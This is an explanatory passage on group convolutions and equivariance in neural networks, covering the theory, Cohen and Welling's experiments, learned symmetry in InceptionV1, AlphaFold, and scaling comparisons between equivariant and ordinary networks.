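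Researchers have since taken up both ideas. *Deep Scale-spaces* (Worrall and Welling, 2019) defines a convolution for changes of scale. Blurring and shrinking an image destroys detail, so these transformations have no inverse. The paper's formula transforms the image, not the kernel, whereas with a group, transforming either gives an equivalent result. For categories, *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2025) develops a theory of neural networks that covers groups, ordered sets and graphs, and proves that such networks can approximate any continuous map that respects the given structure. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2026) works out the case of partially ordered sets in detail.

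### Invariance and equivariance

Olah says very little in the essay about neural networks. Near the end, he writes that group convolutions "naturally extend convolutional neural networks" and promises to explore the resulting networks in the next post, which never appeared. He thanks Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and others for discussing possible applications to neural networks, so he had probably thought further than he wrote. But the essay contains no such network and doesn't use the words "invariance" or "equivariance". (The second is in the title of a later article he co-wrote, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*.) The definitions and the proof below come from other authors.

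Write Lᵤf for the input f after a transformation u, and Φ for a layer or a whole network. Then

Φ is invariant if Φ(Lᵤf) = Φ(f)

Φ is equivariant if Φ(Lᵤf) = LᵤΦ(f)

for every input f and every u in the group. If you turn a photograph of a cat, the label "cat" should stay the same, which is invariance. A drawing of the cat's outline should turn with the photograph, which is equivariance.

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. They argue that equivariance is usually more useful in deep learning, because invariant features can't be used to check whether they are in the right arrangement. A layer that recorded only the presence of two eyes and a mouth could not distinguish a normal face from a scrambled one. A network can stay equivariant until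 the end, then become invariant by averaging its last set of features over all positions.

Group convolution is equivariant. To find the value of the transformed input at a, look up the place that u moved to a, so (Lᵤf)(a) = f(u⁻¹a). Shifting a sound by one step works this way: the new value at time 5 is the old value at time 4. For an input f and a kernel g,

((Lᵤf) ∗ g)(c) = Σ f(u⁻¹a) g(a⁻¹c), over all a

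= Σ f(a′) g(a′⁻¹u⁻¹c), over all a′, substituting a = ua′

= (f ∗ g)(u⁻¹c) = (Lᵤ(f ∗ g))(c)

The substitution doesn't change the sum because multiplying every element of a group by u only reorders the elements. Cohen and Welling give the same proof for cross-correlation.

For the square, transforming f by s and then convolving with g gives the same result as convolving first and then transforming. Transforming f by s puts probability 1/2 on each of s and sr, and convolving that with g puts 1/4 on each of e, s, sr and r³. The kernel g has to be on the right for this to work, whereas in ordinary convolution the side makes no difference. With g on the left, transforming f by r and then convolving puts the probability on r, r², r²s and r³s, while convolving first and then transforming puts it on r, r², s and rs.

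The nonlinear function σ preserves equivariance because it acts on each value separately, so applying it before or after the values move gives the same result. Adding a bias also preserves equivariance if all positions share it. Stacking equivariant layers therefore gives an equivariant network.

### Must an equivariant layer be a convolution?

Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved that, under fairly broad conditions, every linear layer that respects a symmetry has the form of a convolution.

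The proof is short for a finite group when the layer has one input and one output per group element. This version follows Cohen, Geiger and Weiler (2018), in *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces*. Let K(c, a) be the weight from input a to output c, so that output c is Σ K(c, a) f(a). Nothing has tied any weights yet. If the layer is equivariant, transforming the input by u and transforming the output by u must give the same result for every f, which is only possible if

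K(uc, ua) = K(c, a), for all u, a and c

Choosing u = a⁻¹ gives K(c, a) = K(a⁻¹c, e). The weight depends only on a⁻¹c, so we can write it as g(a⁻¹c), and the output becomes Σ f(a) g(a⁻¹c), which is f ∗ g. For the square, the condition reduces 8 × 8 = 64 weights to 8. For shifts, a⁻¹c is c − a, and the condition produces the repeated diagonals of the weight matrix in the previous section. Requiring equivariance therefore forces the weight tying that Olah introduced as a way to save weights.

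Kondor and Trivedi's theorem also covers layers whose neurons do not match the group's elements one to one. It rests on these assumptions:

- The group is compact. Every finite group is compact, and so is the group of all rotations of a sphere, but the group of unlimited shifts of a plane is not. Kondor and Trivedi say in a footnote that their analysis still works for the plane with small modifications.
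- Each layer consists of a linear map followed by a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each value separately. They leave out biases for simplicity.
- Within each layer, the group can move any position to any other. Mathematicians call such a set of positions a homogeneous space.
- The group acts on a layer by moving values from place to place, and every layer has to be equivariant, including the hidden ones.

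The four corners of the square satisfy the third assumption. Two of the eight symmetries, e and sr, leave the top left corner in place. Each corner corresponds to the two symmetries that move the top left corner there. The pixels of a three-by-three image do not satisfy the assumption, because no turn or flip moves the centre pixel to a corner. One would have to treat the centre, the corners and the middles of the sides as three separate sets.

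Under these assumptions, a network is equivariant if and only if all its linear maps are convolutions, in a generalised sense that allows for such pairings. Kondor and Trivedi prove the harder direction with a version of the Fourier transform for groups, in which each coefficient is a matrix instead of a number.

The theorem does not cover every equivariant operation. Zhang's maximum over overlapping windows is equivariant to shifts, but it isn't linear, so it isn't a convolution. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) extends the theory to non-linear maps. The fourth assumption excludes features that have a direction. If you rotate a map of wind directions, each arrow must turn as well as move. Cohen and colleagues included such cases, and remarked that their results would not surprise a professional mathematician, since George Mackey had proved essentially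 similar ones decades earlier. They cite Olah's essay as related work.

Kundu and Kondor (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, removed the requirement that the group be compact. They also dropped the assumption, used in the proof by Cohen and colleagues, that the linear map is an integral against a kernel. On a continuous line, this assumption excludes even the map that leaves every input unchanged, because its kernel would be an infinitely narrow spike. Kundu and Kondor's theorem allows for such spikes as a separate term.

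### Other work of the time

Almost two years before Olah, Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013) argued in *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* that the invariance of convolutional networks is a form of group invariance. In their account, the wiring determines the group, and the trained filters determine how it acts on the data. They considered exact invariance too weak a goal. A single layer that computed the sizes of the Fourier coefficients would be enough if signals only shifted, but real signals also stretch and bend, and the representation should change only slightly when they do. Their plans for future work included a bank of filters made of rotated copies of a single filter.

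*Deep Symmetry Networks* (Gens and Domingos, 2014) presented a working network in the same month as Olah's essay. It also used the eight symmetries of a square as an introductory example. Its "symnets" compute each feature at points of a symmetry group instead of only at positions in the image, and tie the weights across all those points. The experiments used the affine group, which contains shifts, rotations, changes of scale and shears.

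An affine transformation of the plane has six coordinates, so a grid with only ten steps along each would have a million points for every feature. Gens and Domingos therefore evaluated each feature at a few points and interpolated between them, which makes the network only approximately equivariant. In their test on handwritten digits, they searched for the points where the response was strongest. The size of the group is still an obstacle. According to the textbook chapter *Group Convolution on Homogeneous Spaces*, a layer over all rearrangements of n objects needs a value for each of n! elements, which is 3,628,800 for ten objects.

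On digits rotated by random angles, a symnet with one affine layer made roughly half as many errors as a network with one convolutional layer. When training examples were few, the convolutional network needed about eight times as many as the symnet to reach the same accuracy. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys taken from many angles, it needed about four times as many to match a symnet trained on the smallest set. The tests favoured symnets because affine transformations describe the main variation in both collections, exactly for the flat digits and approximately for the toys. The networks were also small, with one or two affine or convolutional layers. Cohen and Welling later avoided the interpolation by choosing smaller groups of shifts, quarter turns and flips that fit the pixel grid exactly.

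## Do networks gain from built-in symmetry, or do they learn it?

Cohen and Welling restricted themselves to shifts, quarter turns and flips, which let them build an exactly equivariant layer from ordinary convolution routines. For example, a kernel might respond where a picture gets brighter from left to right. Their first layer applies it in four orientations and produces four maps, which show where the picture gets brighter to the right, downwards, to the left and upwards. If the picture rotates a quarter turn clockwise, each map rotates with it and moves into the next map's place, because an area that got brighter to the right now gets brighter downwards. Adding flips gives eight orientations and eight maps.

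Later layers convolve over position and orientation together. Their kernels have separate weights for each of the four maps, so a kernel can respond to a rise to the right at one pixel combined with a rise downwards at the pixel to its right. That combination marks the top left corner of a bright square. To detect the same corner after a quarter turn, the layer has to turn both the positions and the orientations, so that the kernel responds to a rise downwards at one pixel combined with a rise to the left at the pixel below. Turning only the positions would produce a detector for some other shape. The group convolution formula makes both changes.

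One set of weights therefore serves every orientation. Ten three-by-three kernels that each read ten groups of four maps have 10 × 10 × 4 × 9 = 3,600 weights and produce 40 maps. An ordinary layer from 40 maps to 40 maps would need 14,400 weights, and 3,600 would be enough only for a layer from 20 maps to 20.

### Cohen and Welling's experiments

The first test used 62,000 handwritten digits rotated by random angles. An ordinary seven-layer network got 5.03% of the test digits wrong, and the best earlier method got 3.98% wrong. With group convolutions over quarter turns and about the same number of weights, the error fell to 2.28%. Cohen and Welling also tried a network that took the maximum over the four orientations after every layer, which makes the features invariant early on. That network's error was 3.21%, which supports their argument that a network should stay equivariant until the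 end.

The second test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The symmetric networks used quarter turns and flips. In the first four comparisons, they again had about as many weights as the ordinary networks. "Augmented" means that the training pictures also appeared flipped and slightly shifted.

| Network | Training pictures | Ordinary, % wrong | Symmetric, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
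| All-CNN | plain | 9.44 | 7.59 |
| All-CNN | augmented | 8.86 | 7.04 |
| ResNet44 | plain | 9.45 | 6.46 |
| ResNet44 | augmented | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Wider ResNet, 26 layers | augmented | 5.27 | 4.19 |

The two error rates the paper highlights, 6.46% and 4.19%, come from different networks, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of augmentation. Within a single network, ResNet44, augmentation alone (5.61%) did better than symmetry alone (6.46%), and combining the two did best.

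The symmetric ResNet44 also does more computation than the ordinary one, though it has about as many weights. Its early layers have 11 kernels each, compared with 32 in the ordinary network, but those 11 kernels produce 88 maps. A layer from 88 maps to 88 takes nearly eight times as many multiplications as one from 32 to 32. Some of the gain may come from this extra computation.

Objects in CIFAR-10 usually appear upright, so the improvement there still suggests that building in quarter turns can help even when whole pictures don't come in every orientation. This is probably because the parts of a picture are more symmetric than the whole. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quick ViTs* that edges, corners and textures occur in many orientations and mirror images even in ordinary photographs.

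Cohen and Welling thank Olah, Robert Gens and three others for helpful discussions, but they don't cite Olah's essay or say what he contributed.

### Symmetry that training produces by itself

An ordinary convolutional network can become equivariant to rotation without being designed for it. As Cohen and Welling noted, if the network learns rotated copies of the same kernel, rotating the image moves the response from one copy to another. They cited evidence from Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) that this happens in AlexNet.

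Olah returned to the subject in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, which appeared in Distill on 8 December 2020, six years to the day after *Groups & Group Convolutions*. Olah and colleagues examined individual neurons in InceptionV1 and found that many were transformed copies of one another:

| Transformation | Examples | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | curves, lines, boundaries between fine and coarse detail | mostly early layers |
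| Scale | circles | small ones early, large ones later |
| Hue | one colour in the centre, the opposite colour around it | up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Reflection | dog snouts, S-curves, a person beside an animal | middle layers |

The curve detectors come in ten orientations. If you rotate a curve that activates one of them, the next one responds instead. Line detectors repeat after half a turn, since a line then looks the same, and some detectors of hatched textures repeat after a quarter turn. Neurons that respond to one hue on the left and the opposite hue on the right vary in both hue and orientation, and swapping the hues has the same effect as half a turn.

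Other families fit the mathematics less well. InceptionV1 has versions of the same dog head detector for short and long snouts, and versions of one feature for humans and dogs. Unlike rotation, lengthening a snout is not a symmetry of the picture. Some families are also missing copies. The team calls all of this equivariance but acknowledges that several examples do not meet the definition from group theory.

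### The weights between families

The same symmetry appears in the connections. A neuron that detects a boundary between fine and coarse detail receives positive weights from fine-detail neurons on one side and from coarse-detail neurons on the other. The next neuron in the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated. Elsewhere, the network combines colour contrast neurons of all orientations into a neuron for a coloured spot, whose response no longer depends on orientation. These weights follow the first pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged.

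When both layers contain rotated families, the weight depends on the angle between the two neurons. Take four curve detectors, a quarter turn apart, in each of two layers. If the symmetry is exact, their connections have this form:

```
a b c d
d a b c
c d a b
b c d a
```

Each letter stands for a small patch of weights, which also rotates from row to row. The patch *a* connects curves of the same orientation and is mostly positive, while *c* connects opposite orientations and is mostly negative. This pattern reduces sixteen connections to four. In training, the network learned to approximately satisfy the condition K(uc, ua) = K(c, a) from the proof that equivariant linear layers are convolutions, although nobody imposed it.

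Someone who works out one curve detector mostly understands the other nine, which considerably reduces the work of understanding the network. The 2020 article extends Olah's earlier comparison of weight tying with a reused function. It compares a network with natural families to a compiled program in which the same function has been copied into the code many times, so a reader who notices the copies has to decipher the function only once.

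The team tested its interpretation by training a network with built-in symmetry. Half of the network's neurons were forced to come in 16 rotations, and the other half were invariant to rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 were real, the new network should develop the same features. It did develop detectors for curves, object boundaries, parted fur and small protrusions. This is some evidence for the interpretation because the prediction could have failed, but the team matched the features by eye, and the untuned network had "abysmal" accuracy.

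### How strong is the evidence?

Almost all the examples come from InceptionV1. Olah chose them, and in some cases the team picked the neurons with the cleanest weights to make the pattern easy to see. The article reports at least some equivariance in every model trained on natural images the team had studied, but it doesn't count the neurons that belong to families or measure how closely their weights match. The copies are also inexact, so a reader who relies on the pattern may miss an exception in one neuron that the rest of its family lacks.

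Later work confirms the families but suggests that single neurons are the wrong unit for describing them. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, showed InceptionV1 each picture in 16 rotations, with and without a flip, and trained a program to find features that explained the responses to all 32 versions. The features fell into clusters that largely matched the hand-picked families, and the program also recovered that lines repeat after half a turn and curves only after a full one. This removes much of the worry about hand-picking, but the result covers only one layer of the same network, and the method can find only the symmetries it is given.

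Gorton's earlier paper, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), had already filled several gaps in the curve family by finding the missing orientations spread over combinations of neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) recovers a single continuous feature for curve orientation. On this account, the ten neurons are coarse samples from a circle, which would explain both why the family is regular and why it has gaps.

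*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) found more learned equivariance in networks trained on augmented data, in those with convolutional layers and, perhaps surprisingly, in those with less capacity. Networks whose intermediate features were more equivariant to shifts also tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, but this correlation doesn't show whether the equivariance caused the accuracy.

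### The case of AlphaFold

If training produces the copies anyway, building them in may be unnecessary. Doing so restricts the design, often takes more computation, and can be harmful where the symmetry is only approximate. Defenders of built-in symmetry reply that it holds exactly for every input, including kinds that never occurred in training, and that the network doesn't have to use training examples to learn it.

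AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known case of a team switching from built-in symmetry to learned symmetry. A protein has no preferred orientation, so the part of AlphaFold 2 that produced the final structure was equivariant to rotations and shifts in three dimensions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced that part with a module that works directly on atom coordinates and uses random rotations and shifts instead of equivariant processing.

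AlphaFold 3's developers gave two reasons for dropping built-in equivariance. Removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module had reduced accuracy only modestly, and the module's way of describing proteins was awkward to extend to other molecules. AlphaFold 3 outperformed its predecessor at predicting protein complexes, so a leading system can do without built-in equivariance. But we can't tell whether dropping it helped, because the team also changed the training procedure, the data and much of the rest of the network.

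### Does the advantage last as networks grow?

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with one of similar design that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in three dimensions. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Given two moments in a scene, each network had to predict the position of every object at the next moment. The team trained both networks in runs of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

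With little data, the equivariant network was far better, but data augmentation closed the gap once the ordinary transformer had trained on the same examples thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, augmentation made no difference. The equivariant network still had about half the error of the ordinary transformer at every compute budget, so its advantage was not only that it needed less data. According to the team's fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

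In practice it may be much smaller. Two networks that used the same number of operations could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently. In the fitted curves, the ratio of errors also falls from about 2.3 at the smallest compute budget to 1.8 at the largest, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the ratio could be constant. The largest budget was a millionth of what the biggest language models of the time used.

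Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows. Their networks predicted the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, using 34 million training examples. In each case the error fell as a power of the computation, C, but the powers differed:

| Network | Error falls as | Reduction from 10 times the computation |
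|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | C^−0.142 | 28% |
| Equivariant, with simple vectors | C^−0.173 | 33% |
| Built on distances and angles | C^−0.255 | 44% |
| Equivariant, with richer geometric features | C^−0.403 | 60% |

Brehmer and colleagues found the same ordering when they measured training time instead of operations, which answers the main objection to their result. Augmentation prevented overfitting when they trained on only 1% of the data, but it did not improve the power. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not improve it either, and training then took six times as much compute.

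These results are strong, but they do not isolate the effect of symmetry, because the four networks also differ in how many atoms they process together and in how they represent geometry. The best network was already exactly equivariant, yet it improved further when its features became more detailed, so at least part of the difference must come from something other than equivariance. The largest models fitted on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, and the comparison left out ordinary transformers because the ones tested trained unstably. Both studies found that equivariance helps on exactly symmetric physical problems at moderate scale, but whether the benefit grows with scale remains unsettled.

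### Image networks that save computation

Nordström and colleagues argued that built-in symmetry can reduce the computation an image model needs. They built the eight symmetries of the square into vision transformers and used the Fourier transform for groups, the tool from Kondor and Trivedi's proof. An equivariant map from eight numbers to eight has only eight distinct weights, but applying it directly takes 64 multiplications, as many as a map without the symmetry. After the transform, four of the numbers need one multiplication each and the other four need eight in total, which makes 12, so the layer needs 5.33 times fewer operations.

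They trained a standard transformer and two symmetric versions on ImageNet and compared them. In one symmetric version, the final features don't change when the image is rotated or flipped. The other is symmetric only in the first half of its layers, so the ordinary layers that follow can use the fact that photographs are upright.

| Network | Operations per image, billions | Accuracy | Change on rotated pictures, points |
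|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 167.8 | 84.6% | −12.6 |
| Invariant | 104.0 | 84.7% | 0.0 |
| Symmetric in the first half | 102.3 | 85.0% | −13.4 |

Both symmetric versions matched the standard network with roughly 40% fewer operations, but processed only about 16% more images per second because the hardware handles small matrices less efficiently. The team expects that in wider networks the saving in time will approach the saving in operations.

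The last column shows the limits of learned symmetry. The standard network may well contain rotated families of edge and curve detectors, but its final output depends heavily on the picture's orientation. That is sensible for holiday photographs, and the half-symmetric network was the most accurate for the same reason. It is a defect for pictures with no natural orientation, such as photographs of white blood cells, where the invariant network outperformed the standard one on most measures.

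*A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) extended the approach to other sets of rotations and reflections, including the six-fold symmetry of a hexagonal grid. Its preliminary results also show higher accuracy with the same number of weights.

### Can augmentation replace it?

Earlier comparisons have had mixed results. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites one in which equivariant networks had no advantage at classifying images, and another in which they did clearly better than ordinary networks at dividing spherical images into regions. Using larger ordinary networks and more data narrowed the gap in the second comparison but did not close it.

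Two small experiments from June 2026 help explain the disagreement. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a network trained on augmented data never matched the accuracy of an equivariant one. However, the equivariant network in effect averaged over all transformed versions of each test input, while the augmented network saw only one. Averaging the augmented network's outputs in the same way might have changed the result. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) found that a network trained with every transformation could match the equivariant network's score on the task, but its outputs never became exactly symmetric. Which method is better therefore depends partly on whether a user needs a good average score or a guarantee of exact symmetry.

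### Olah's later view of his 2014 ideas

In 2014 Olah also tried to use topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, to understand neural networks. One of his posts from 2014 was the basis for the article *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025). In a Hacker News discussion of the article in May 2025, he wrote that he had tried hard to make topology useful, but after a decade "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it".

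He had found two other ideas more useful. One is that features correspond to directions in a network, or particular combinations of neuron outputs. The other is that connected features form circuits, like those between the curve detectors. He did not mention group convolutions, so he was not judging them in that comment. When another reader brought up symmetry in physics, Olah recommended the 2020 article for "how symmetry falls out of circuit analysis".
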